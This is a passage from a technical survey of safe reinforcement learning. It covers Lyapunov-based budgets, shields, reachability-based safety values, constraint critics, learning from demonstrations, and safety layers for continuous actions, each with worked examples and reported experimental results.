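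When the agent adds up these rewards over a run, every value of Φ cancels except the last. The sum is the total original reward minus the final Φ, so the agent is penalized only for the violation that remains at the end.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty, to the state, while here the penalty follows directly from z. The reward function on the enlarged state never changes, so the learner has a fixed objective. The change in z is also known exactly, so the learner only has to estimate the original transition probabilities.

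Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than √T over T steps, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier efficient algorithms for this general class of problems had a rate of T^(2/3). At a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. In a simulation of 32,000 steps, the new method lost less reward and violated the limit less than a recent method that adjusts a penalty on violations.

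This result allows temporary violations that careful steps can offset, so it does not give a safe action set. It also needs a very large table, because for 10,000 steps, z can take about four million values for every original state. The engineer must know in advance by how much some policy can beat the limit, and how much the best policy's long-term values vary between states.

### An allowance for every state

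Lyapunov functions come from control theory, where they describe a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system keeps losing. Chow and colleagues use one to divide an expected budget among states. They assume that runs end within a fixed number of steps and that the engineer already has a baseline policy π_B that meets the budget B. A function L is then a Lyapunov function if it meets three conditions:

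1. L(s) is never negative, and it is zero once the run has ended.
2. L(s_0) ≤ B at the starting state s_0.
3. In every other state, and at the start, the baseline policy satisfies the inequality below.

sum over a of π_B(a | s) · [ c(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

L(s) acts as an allowance for the rest of the run. The inequality requires it to be at least the expected cost of the current step plus the average allowance for the next state.

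Let F_L(s) be the set of all action probabilities that satisfy the same inequality in place of the baseline's. Any policy that chooses from F_L(s) in every state stays within the budget on average. To see why, apply the inequality at the start, then at the next state, and so on:

L(s_0) ≥ E[c_0 + L(s_1)] ≥ E[c_0 + c_1 + L(s_2)] ≥ … ≥ E[total cost]

The last allowance disappears because L is zero at the end. Since L(s_0) is at most B, so is the expected total cost.

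The parcel robot again passes four people if it takes the lobby and one if it takes the corridor, and its budget is an average of two per trip. L is 2 at the depot and the junction, and 0 at the door. If the robot takes the lobby with probability p, the inequality at the junction is 4p + (1 − p) ≤ 2, so p can be at most 1/3. This limit allows the best policy, p = 1/3, which no list of safe actions could express.

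An extra bit of memory also lets the method limit the probability of ever entering a dangerous area. The bit records whether the agent has been there before, and only the first visit has a cost of 1. The expected total cost then equals the probability of entering, so an ordinary budget can limit that probability.

### The safe Bellman operator

Once L is fixed, Chow and colleagues replace the maximum over safe actions with a maximum over safe probabilities:

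(T_L V)(s) = max over π in F_L(s) of sum over a of π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The operator takes a minimum because the method minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The sets F_L(s) stay fixed while the program applies the operator, so the operator is again a contraction, with the limit on run length taking the place of the discount factor.

The baseline's expected future cost is always a valid choice of L, but it can be far too strict. If the robot's baseline always takes the corridor, this choice gives L = 1 at the junction, which rules out the lobby. Chow and colleagues therefore add the unused part of the budget to the costs before calculating L. In a simple version, they spread this unused amount evenly over the expected number of steps.

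The robot's baseline leaves one person of the budget unused over two moves, which adds 0.5 to each move's allowance. The allowance at the junction rises to 1.5, and the robot may take the lobby with probability 1/6. That policy becomes the next baseline and leaves 0.5 unused, so the allowance rises to 1.75 and the probability to 1/4. The probabilities keep rising towards 1/3.

Safe policy iteration is the planning method that repeats this step. Each new policy has at least as high an expected reward as the previous one, and it meets the budget if the previous one did. An engineer can therefore stop after any round and have a usable policy.

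### Why the starting policy matters

For the operator to find the best policy, that policy must satisfy the inequality in every state. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable L exists and can be constructed if the baseline is close enough to the optimum. Part of their condition requires the two policies' action probabilities to differ, in every state, by at most

(B − C_B) / (2 · H² · c_max)

Here C_B is the baseline's expected cost, H is the length of the longest possible run and c_max is the highest cost of a single step. The difference is the total variation distance, which for two actions is how much the probability of either one differs.

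This distance is very small. For the robot, with two moves and at most four people per move, it is 1/32, but the corridor baseline differs from the best policy by 1/3. The robot reached the best policy anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With runs of 200 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a budget of 5, the permitted difference is at most 1 in 16,000, and a baseline that close hardly needs improving. The condition is also hard to check, because an engineer would have to estimate the baseline's distance from a policy that is still unknown.

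The practical algorithms build L without assuming this condition, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy. The lottery example shows how they can get stuck. Suppose the limit on expected bankruptcy is 0.28, and the baseline squanders after a win and saves after a loss. This leaves no budget to distribute. The allowance after a loss stays at 0.2, which permits only saving. After a win it is 1, which permits the more enjoyable choice, squandering. The policy therefore never changes, and its expected enjoyment is 14. Saving after a win and squandering after 53 percent of losses would meet the same limit and give 16.75, but the method cannot move the allowance from winners to losers.

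### Safe DQN

Safe DQN uses neural networks for the same calculation. One network estimates future reward, a second estimates future constraint cost under the baseline, and a third estimates the number of steps left. In outline, the program repeats these steps:

1. Act with the current policy, store the transitions, and train the cost and step networks on random batches from the buffer.
2. Subtract the baseline's expected cost at the start from the budget, and divide the result by the expected number of steps. This gives the extra allowance per step, ε.
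3. Add ε times the estimated number of steps to the estimated cost. This gives Q_L(s, a), the allowance that each action would use.
4. In each sampled next state, find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward, subject to the average of Q_L exceeding the baseline's average by at most ε.
5. Use those probabilities in the DQN target for reward, and train a policy network to reproduce them.
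6. From time to time, make the current policy the new baseline.

Step 4 solves a small linear program in each state. For the robot's first round, ε is 0.5 and the lobby uses three more units than the corridor, so the program again allows the lobby with probability 1/6. The main change from constrained DQN is that the target averages the action values, weighted by the permitted probabilities, instead of using the value of one permitted action.

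### The grid tests

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to reach a destination quickly while passing through obstacles at most five times on average. Five percent of its moves went in a random direction. The researchers varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50 percent and averaged the results over 20 trials.

They first gave every planner the exact transition probabilities:

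| Method | Kept to the limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Always | Good at all obstacle densities |
| Safe value iteration | Always | Near the best with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrange multiplier | Not with many obstacles | Near the best in most settings |
| Two surrogate limits | Always | Little better than the cautious starting policy |

A surrogate limit is a stricter rule that is easier to enforce. One of the two surrogates divides the budget equally among the steps. With a budget of 5 and at most 200 steps, the expected cost of each step must be at most 0.025, even if the agent has to cross only one obstacle in the whole run. The Lyapunov methods did better because they can set different limits for different states.

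The linear program for occupancy measures finds the exact optimum, but it took over 9,500 seconds on a larger grid of 60 by 60. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, with about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each.

The researchers then tested safe DQN without the transition probabilities, using budgets of 1 and 5. The agent saw either its coded position or an image of the map. Safe DQN earned good rewards, in some cases close to those of ordinary DQN. Once it found a safe policy, its policies stayed safe for the rest of training. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and broke the limit more, even though the researchers had searched extensively for good multipliers. Adjusting the multiplier during training gave similar or worse results.

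These learning tests started from a random policy to make the task harder, so they do not show that the agent is safe from the first episode. Guaranteeing that requires a safe baseline policy and accurate estimates. The tests also used only one kind of maze, in which an agent can recover from hitting an obstacle.

### What has followed

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe later developments. In 2019, Chow and others extended the approach to continuous actions and tested it on simulated robots and real-world indoor navigation. In 2020, Huh and colleagues added a separate exploration policy that drives the agent around the edge of the safe region, where it can learn more than in the middle. Another method used a transformer network to predict the average and variance of future violations, so the agent could avoid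 actions with uncertain consequences.

The need for a safe starting policy remains an open problem, especially for robots that must not fail while looking for one. Kushwaha and Biron add that the set of permitted actions can be empty or very sensitive to small numerical errors, and that strict limits can suppress exploration. A learned Lyapunov function may also satisfy its inequality on the training data but violate it elsewhere. In the derivation above, a single state with too large an allowance breaks the chain of inequalities, and the agent can then exceed its budget while passing every local check.

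## Where does the safe action set come from when nobody supplies it?

The restricted maximum needs a test that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. For a simple system, an engineer can write this test by hand, like the formula for the braking car or the braking-distance check that De Cooman and Suykens used on the motorway. Few systems have such a formula. For the rest, the engineer can compute the test from a rough model, let the agent learn it from failures, or infer it from the behaviour of someone who stays safe.

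### Shields computed from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the permitted actions from a specification and an abstraction. The specification states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The abstraction is a coarse model of what the environment might do, without probabilities.

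Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent controls the inlet valve and has to learn to save energy. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. The engineer doesn't have to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

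A program turns these descriptions into a shield in four steps:

1. It converts the specification into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of whatever the rules depend on, such as the time since the valve last changed.
2. It combines the automaton with the abstraction to form a game. In each turn, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
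3. It finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can obey the rules for ever, whatever the environment does. This is the backward pruning that finds viable states, applied to the worst case.
4. In each state, it permits the actions that are certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres and fill a tank that held 94. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than four litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain the last three.

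If the shield gives the agent this list before each choice, the list is a safe action set, and the convergence argument for single-step constraints applies. The agent's state must then include the shield's own state, such as the time since the last switch. The shield can instead sit behind the agent and replace unsafe actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes this arrangement as appealing because it treats the existing policy as a black box and intervenes only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. If the policy was trained without the shield, this arrangement can still lose reward in the same way as Safe Policy Extraction.

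Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took about two seconds or less to compute. A car that learned with a DQN and a shield never crashed, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game, the shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged.

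These guarantees hold only while the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. If a faulty valve let in three litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the game, any state where the environment breaks the abstraction counts as a win for the controller, so the shield offers no protection there.

Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers everything the real system might do that matters for safety. Without a conformant model, none of the provably safe methods they survey applies. The model can be much simpler than the real system, but simplifying it may rule out safe actions. They add that engineers often weaken the specification to "legal" safety, which doesn't count accidents that other road users cause and the agent can't avoid.

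### A safety value that records the worst moment

Suppose the engineer has no such model but can measure how close the system is to failure. The margin g(s) is negative if the state s is a failure, and zero or positive otherwise. For the braking car, g can be the distance to the wall, which becomes negative once the car has passed it. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, defines the safety value of a state as the worst margin of the whole run under the best possible policy:

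V(s) = max over policies of min over t of g(s_t)

A state is viable exactly when V(s) is at least zero.

An ordinary Q-function adds up its rewards, but adding up margins would give the wrong answer. A car that spends nine steps ten metres from the wall and then ends up one metre past it totals 89, while a car that stays one metre from the wall for all ten steps totals 10. The minimum margin ranks them correctly, because it is −1 for the first car and 1 for the second.

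A sum of costs can work if safe steps add nothing to it, because then they can't offset a failure. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a running cost whose total is negative in exactly the states from which the system can reach a target set within a time limit.

The definition of V leads to the Bellman equation V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }, but this equation can have more than one solution. For a car that always stays parked five metres from the wall, it becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true for every V up to 5. A learner that started with the wrong estimate of −3 would never correct it.

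Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor. For a deterministic system, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

Q_safe(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q_safe(s′, a′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues. The run ends immediately with probability 1 − γ, in which case the current margin is the final score. The update is now a contraction, so it has a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that this lets agents learn the safety value from experience by the usual methods. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.5 + 0.9 · min{5, V}, whose only solution is 5.

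The safe action set then contains the actions with a Q_safe of at least zero. Because Q_safe assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on, the set doesn't depend on the task. An engineer can learn the safe sets first, then keep them fixed while learning the task's Q-function with the maximum restricted to safe actions.

However, discounting can make the sign wrong. Suppose the car accelerates from distance 5 and speed 2. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it will crash, with distances of 5, 2, 0 and −1. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the crash gives −0.9, −0.61 and finally −0.05 for accelerating, which correctly marks the action as unsafe. With γ = 0.8, the value for accelerating is 0.81, so the action looks safe, because the large starting distance counts for too much.

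The error can only make an unsafe state look safe. A viable state never gets a negative value, because some policy keeps every margin in the calculation at zero or above. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, so in a finite deterministic problem every sign is correct once γ is close enough to 1. In their neural-network experiments, Rao and colleagues therefore raise the discount factor for safety from 0.85 to 0.99 during training.

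*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by using a different score. A run that reaches a known safe base after k steps without breaking a limit scores β^k, where β is the discount factor. Any other run scores 0. For the car, the base could be the set of parked states. Discounting lowers a successful run's score but never to zero, so for any fixed policy the same states have a positive score with and without discounting. When transitions are random, a positive score shows only that safe arrival is possible.

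### Constraint critics that estimate the chance of failure

Requiring safety in the worst case is too strict for some random systems. For example, if each attempt to brake can fail, pruning leaves only parked cars in the viable set. A constraint critic can instead estimate the probability of failure. After each step, the learner moves its estimate R(s, a) towards 1 if the next state is a failure, and otherwise towards γ · R(s′, π(s′)), where π is the current policy. The safe action set contains the actions whose estimate is below a chosen threshold. SafeDQN's crash-prediction network is a critic of this general kind.

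If a car's brakes fail 1 percent of the time, a car moving at speed 1 with no distance left has a 1 percent chance of passing the wall. At distance 1 the brakes would have to fail twice in a row, so the risk is one in 10,000, and at distance 2 it is one in a million. With a risk threshold of one in 1,000, the car can get as close as distance 1 at that speed.

The safe sets depend on which policy the critic evaluates. If it evaluates the policy being learned, the sets change with that policy and can oscillate, as in the example by Lee and colleagues. If it estimates risk under the most cautious policy from the next step on, the sets stay fixed, but the agent may never become cautious. An agent that takes a new one-in-1,000 risk of failure at each of 1,000 steps fails in about 63 percent of runs.

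Discounting also hides distant failures. With γ = 0.99, a certain crash 100 steps away has an estimated probability of only 0.37.

### Learning safety and the task together

In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed a way to learn the safety value and the task value at the same time, without ever listing the safe actions. The safety table Y evaluates the policy being learned, and the task table Q uses Y as a cap:

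Y(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), E[ Y(s′, π(s′)) ] }

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ · min{ r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], Y(s, a) }

The policy π takes the action with the highest Q. The right-hand side of the second equation is the joint Bellman operator. In the full version, an adversary sees each action and then chooses the most harmful disturbance.

Rewards are never negative here, and the engineer multiplies the margin g by a large number K. If an action is safe, g and Y are then larger than any possible task value, so neither minimum has an effect and the second equation reduces to the ordinary r + γ · E[max Q]. If an action leads to failure, Y is strongly negative and pulls Q below zero. Taking the ordinary maximum over Q then avoids the action without a list of safe actions.

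The braking car shows both cases when K = 100 and γ = 0.9. At distance 5 and speed 2, the best safe way to stop has a safety value of 85, so it keeps its full task value of 4.61. Accelerating has a task value of 4.8 but a safety value of −4.9, so its joint value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 4.9 = −4.11. If K were 1, the best safe path would have a safety value of only 0.85. The cap would then remove most of its task value, and the agent would rank safe actions largely by their safety margins.

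Each table's update is a contraction while the other table stays fixed, but the combined update may not be. Suppose two routes have task values of 5.00 and 5.01. Changing one entry of Q by 0.02 can switch the policy to the other route. If that route is far more dangerous, this small change in Q causes a large change in the safety values, Y, which in turn changes Q.

Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety table Y learn faster than Q, so that the policy hardly changes while Y adjusts to it. The ratio of Q's learning rate to Y's must shrink to zero, as it does with rates of 1/n for Q and 1/n^0.6 for Y at step n. When two actions tie, Y may keep moving between the values for several policies, so the proof tracks a set of possible values instead of a single one.

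The theorem states that the learned values converge to tables whose policy is safe and earns the most reward of any safe policy. It covers finite tables and has four main conditions:

- The learned values must end up close to a table that already separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The proof shows that learning then closes the remaining gap, but not that it gets that close from every starting point.
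- The safety table must give a negative value to every action that might leave the viable states. This can fail for rare accidents, because the update averages over the next states. An action with a 99 percent chance of a value of 5 and a 1 percent chance of −1 has an average of 4.94.
- The safe policies must keep some positive margin δ, measured before scaling by K.
- K must be at least (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ), where R_max is the highest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 1,010. If δ is zero, no finite K is guaranteed to give the best policy, though the loss may shrink as K grows.

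### The results for tables and networks

Rao and colleagues first computed the joint values exactly for an object on a line, with 60,379 states and nine actions. The object had to stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward was highest just outside that boundary. Every method except theirs received the exact safe action set. No method broke the limit, and the table shows how much value each lost relative to the best safe policy, in units where the highest reward for a step is 1.

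| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the restricted maximum | 0 | 0 |
| Best safe action by unconstrained task values | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Safe action nearest to the unconstrained choice | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Safest action whenever the unconstrained choice is unsafe | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint operator, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint operator, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
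| Joint operator, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

The top two rows compare the target of constrained Q-learning with Safe Policy Extraction under identical rules. The restricted maximum does better, but here the filter loses less reward than the most that a single step can earn. The joint operator matches the restricted maximum without being given the safe set, if K is large enough. With half the necessary K, it does worse on average than the simple filter.

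For larger problems, they built a neural-network version, JointSAC, and tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks. An adversary pushed the robot's body to make it fall or break a speed limit. They trained each method five times per task and ran 300 test episodes after each training run. JointSAC averaged at most 0.03 steps in violation per episode on every task and zero on seven of them.

JointSAC got the most reward on six tasks. On four others, a method with a Lagrange multiplier got more reward but broke the limits more often. On the last task, two methods matched JointSAC with no violations. A safety filter was about as safe as JointSAC on most tasks, but on a hopping robot its reward was 1,170, compared with 3,267 for JointSAC.

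The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network for Q learns at a vanishing fraction of the speed of the network for Y, and here it learned at half the speed. The researchers set K between 200 and 1,200 by trial, because larger values could make training unstable.

### Is the agent safe while it learns the set?

A shield protects the agent from the first action onward, because the engineer computes it before training. An agent that learns the boundary from experience usually has to cross it. Lim and colleagues point out that even a safety critic needs unsafe transitions to estimate risk. In the braking example, an agent that tried 1,000 times to stop with no distance left would crash about ten times, and its estimate of the 1 percent risk would still be rough.

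The joint operator has the same limitation. Rao and colleagues state that their safety result concerns the policy a given table produces, and that safety throughout training would also require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore. In one experiment, they rewarded a pole-balancing cart for moving right. The region the agent could keep safe grew towards the right-hand limit first, because the safety table evaluates the reward-seeking policy.

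An engineer can let these failures happen in a simulator, but the learned boundary is then only as good as the simulator. If the agent uses a table and transitions are deterministic, it can also avoid repeating a failure by ruling out each action that has caused one, as in the method of Castellano and colleagues. This limits the number of failures but does not prevent the first.

### Staying near behaviour that is already safe

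Safe-Support Q-Learning, which Lim and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to avoid failures altogether. The agent collects data only with a trusted behaviour policy, which also shapes its learning target. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must be random enough to try a range of safe actions. The agent then derives its final policy from the learned Q-function.

This leaves the agent with no information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. An untried action's table entry keeps its initial value whether the action is deadly or harmless, so the learning target gives untried actions little weight.

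The weight isn't zero, however, because the method mixes a small share of uniformly random choice into the behaviour policy when it computes the target. Suppose the parcel robot has only ever used the corridor, worth 6, and this share is 10 percent, which gives the lobby a probability of 0.05. With λ = 1, the target's value for the junction is

ln(0.95 · e⁶ + 0.05 · e⁰) ≈ 5.95

if the lobby's entry started at 0. If it started at 10, the result would be 7.3, and an action that the robot had never tried would raise the estimate.

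The final policy gives each action a probability proportional to its smoothed behaviour probability times exp(Q/λ). With an initial entry of 0, the robot would still use the lobby on about one trip in 7,700. Starting at 0 also works only if rewards are mostly positive. If every step had a negative reward, an untried action would look like the best one because its value would still be 0.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard tasks, with five training runs each. On FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data. Both methods did better than the behaviour policy that supplied the data, but ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value of the squares near the holes.

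On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the method reached the best possible performance with two discrete actions, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. At the highest return, it kept the pole closer to upright than the comparison methods did. It did poorly with continuous actions and a behaviour policy fitted to recordings, and some of the other methods got higher returns by going beyond the data.

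The experiments compared the method with ordinary DQN and methods for learning from fixed data, none of which uses safety constraints. The results therefore don't show whether it is safer than a shield or a constraint critic.

Lim and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy stays within the safe states, but they call this assumption "primarily conceptual". A policy fitted to safe recordings can still give some probability to unsafe actions, so they train only on the recordings and never let the fitted policy control the system. This protects the system during training, but the final policy may still have to act in states that the recordings don't cover.

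### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Sometimes even people who act safely can't state the rules they follow. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers these rules from demonstrations, often by looking for the smallest set of limits that would explain the behaviour. But many different sets can explain the same demonstrations. If the parcel robot's demonstrators always took the corridor, they may have been avoiding crowds or preferred the corridor for another reason.

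Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the rules. Their method, SafeQIL, assumes that the agent can see the task reward but not the costs. A network called a discriminator learns to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. SafeQIL uses this estimate in two ways:

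1. The less a state looks like the demonstrations, the more the learner replaces the task reward with a penalty, log φ(s). The penalty is about −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01.
2. In unfamiliar states, the learner penalises any Q-value above a cap, which it takes from the closest demonstrated state. If the cap is 6, a value of 10 adds (10 − 6)² = 16 to the training loss, while a value of 4 adds nothing.

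The cap stops the agent from pursuing high rewards in states that no demonstrator visited. The published formula for the closest state conflicts with the description in the text, because minimising cosine similarity would select the least similar state.

The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person steering by keyboard. They trained each method three times. The table compares SafeQIL with an agent that ignores safety and with VICRL, an earlier method that infers the constraints.

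| Task | Cost, no constraints | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 | 63 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 5 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 35 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 56 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30 to 92 percent compared with the agent that ignored safety. But the human demonstrators had no costs on any task, and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three tasks, though its reward fell to −14.1 on the button task and −9.1 on the pushing task.

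It is also unclear how much the cap helps. On the first task, removing it lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but made the three training runs differ much more from one another. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the cap makes safety more consistent, but this is hard to establish with so few runs.

Demonstrations don't keep the SafeQIL agent safe during training either. Half of the samples in each update come from the agent's own runs, and nothing prevents those runs from entering unsafe states.

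## How is a safe action chosen when actions are continuous?

The lane-changing agent had three actions, so finding the restricted maximum meant comparing at most three numbers. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the learner has to solve an optimisation problem for every transition in every training batch, and the function it maximises is a neural network that may have many local peaks. Dividing the range into steps helps only when there are few controls, since a six-joint robot arm with ten values per joint already has a million possible actions.

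When actions are continuous, most programs train a second network, the actor, to output a good action directly. The Q-network, or critic, estimates the value of that action, and the program adjusts the actor along the gradient that raises the estimate. The actor replaces the step that chooses the highest-valued action from the safe set, so the program needs another way to keep actions inside that set.

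### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Suppose a car can steer between −10 and 10 degrees, only angles from −4 to 4 are currently safe, and the actor proposes 9.

- **Masking** lets the agent choose only within the safe set. A simple mask shrinks the full range to the safe one, so 9 becomes 9 × 4/10 = 3.6.
- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, either a random one or the output of a fail-safe controller, such as 0.
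- **Projection** moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action, which is 4.

The shrinking mask also changes safe proposals. It turns an angle of 2 into 0.8, while replacement and projection would leave it unchanged. The methods also affect exploration differently. Projection concentrates unsafe proposals on the boundary of the safe set, random replacement spreads them evenly across it, and shrinking preserves the shape of the actor's distribution.

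### The safety layer

Projection usually means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced it to a few lines of arithmetic. Their safety layer works with a physical measurement that must not exceed a threshold β, such as the temperature in a data centre. It assumes that the next measurement depends linearly on the action:

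c(s, a) ≈ c₀ + k · a

Here c₀ is the present measurement and k lists its sensitivity to each control. The product k · a multiplies each control by the matching sensitivity and adds the results. A neural network trained on recorded single steps predicts k in each state.

Let u be the proposed action. If c₀ + k · u is at most β, the layer changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for the closest action that meets the limit. Moving the action at right angles to k would not change the predicted measurement, so the shortest correction runs along k:

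a = u − λk

Substituting this into c₀ + k · a = β gives

λ = (c₀ + k · u − β) / (k · k)

The numerator is the predicted excess over the threshold. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero. λ is the Lagrange multiplier of a small optimization problem that the layer solves from scratch at each step, so it needs no gradual adjustment.

Suppose the temperature is 25 degrees and must not exceed 26. One unit of extra server load adds two degrees and one unit of extra cooling removes one, so k = (2, −1). The actor proposes two units of load and one of cooling. The predicted temperature is 25 + 4 − 1 = 28, which is two degrees too high. Since k · k = 5, λ is 2/5 = 0.4, and the corrected action is

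(2, 1) − 0.4 · (2, −1) = (1.2, 1.4)

The predicted temperature is now 25 + 2.4 − 1.4 = 26.

With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This can fail when two limits matter at once. For example, if a second limit caps extra cooling at 1.2 units, the proposed action obeys it but the corrected action breaks it. A general solver would find the closest action that meets both limits, (1.1, 1.2). Dalal and colleagues suggest combining related limits into one measurement, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls.

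The layer was tested in simulations where an object had to stay away from boundaries. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, it prevented every violation while the agent learned, and the agent learned faster than without it. But those random actions could themselves break a limit, which ended the episode early.

### When the linear model misleads

A linear model can underestimate the effect of a large action. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a small increase in speed adds about 4 metres for each extra metre per second. If an action increases the speed by 10 metres per second, a linear model with this slope predicts a stopping distance of 80 metres, but the true distance is 90. If the road is clear for 85 metres, the layer allows the action even though it is unsafe.

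The formula also predicts that nothing changes when every control is at zero, but a car rolling towards a wall keeps getting closer. Dalal and colleagues allow for this inertia by setting the limit slightly before the real boundary. A very small sensitivity can also make the correction too large, because the layer divides by it. If the predicted excess is 2 and the only sensitivity is 0.01, the correction is 200 units, probably more than the machine can deliver.

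Even a perfect one-step prediction would not stop the braking car from accelerating at distance 5 and speed 2, because the crash comes more than one step later. Dalal and colleagues intend the layer for physical systems in which one or a few steps are enough to restore safety. For other systems, an engineer would have to apply the layer to a measure of viability instead of the immediate distance.

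### What should the learner record?

Suppose the car proposes 9 degrees and the program executes 4. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step for training:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 | Reward received |
| Penalty | 9 | Reward received, minus a penalty for the unsafe proposal |
| Safe action | 4 | Reward received |
| Both | 9 and 4, as separate records | With the penalty for 9, without it for 4 |

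As with a table of values, a program that stores proposed actions can keep the ordinary learning target, but one that stores only executed actions needs a restricted target. If the program uses an actor, it computes the restricted target by correcting the actor's proposed action in the next state and then using the corrected action's value.

On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the stored actions came from the current policy, which isn't true of a corrected action. Off-policy methods can learn from either the original action or the corrected one.

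### Action aliasing

With projection, proposals of 5, 7 and 9 degrees all become 4, so they lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A critic trained on proposals correctly gives all three the same value, so its gradient at those proposals is zero. If the best angle is 1 degree, an actor that proposes 9 gets no gradient to lower its proposal, and the car keeps steering at 4. With several controls, the gradient is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but at a corner of the safe set it is zero in more directions.

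Training the critic on executed actions means the program has to calculate how the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. For proposals between 5 and 9 degrees, the executed action doesn't change, so the gradient is again zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs can reach the same best performance, but one can be easier to train. A critic trained on proposals always has some error, which can leave a slight slope where the true values are flat. In the other design, the projection itself makes the slope zero, however inaccurate the critic is.

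They tested this with TD3, an algorithm whose actor outputs a single action, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. Storing proposed actions worked clearly better than storing executed ones for a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. On a pendulum, the two designs were about equal. Several runs that stored executed actions never converged. With A2C, an algorithm whose actor outputs probabilities and whose critic evaluates only states, both designs make identical updates and gave the same results.

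A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction restores the missing gradient. With a weight of 1, proposing 9 degrees incurs a penalty of 25 and proposing 5 incurs a penalty of 1, so the actor moves back towards 4. An actor that outputs a single action can avoid the penalty without losing reward by proposing the action that the projection would have produced. The penalty can be a minor part of the reward. In *SAFTER* (2026), the correction term has a weight of −0.05, compared with 4 for progress towards the goal.

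Markgraf and colleagues tried two remedies for the design that stores executed actions. One penalises the distance between the actor's current proposal and the safe set, which can pull the actor only as far as the boundary. The other trains a second critic to estimate all future penalties, which can guide the actor further inside the set. Both improved TD3 on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of them matched or beat storing proposals with a penalty, but storing executed actions took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The main results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so an engineer who cannot tune the weight may gain less.

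Rao and colleagues combine safety and the task in one value function partly, they say, because filters cause aliasing and make jerky corrections near the boundary.

### The provably safe benchmark

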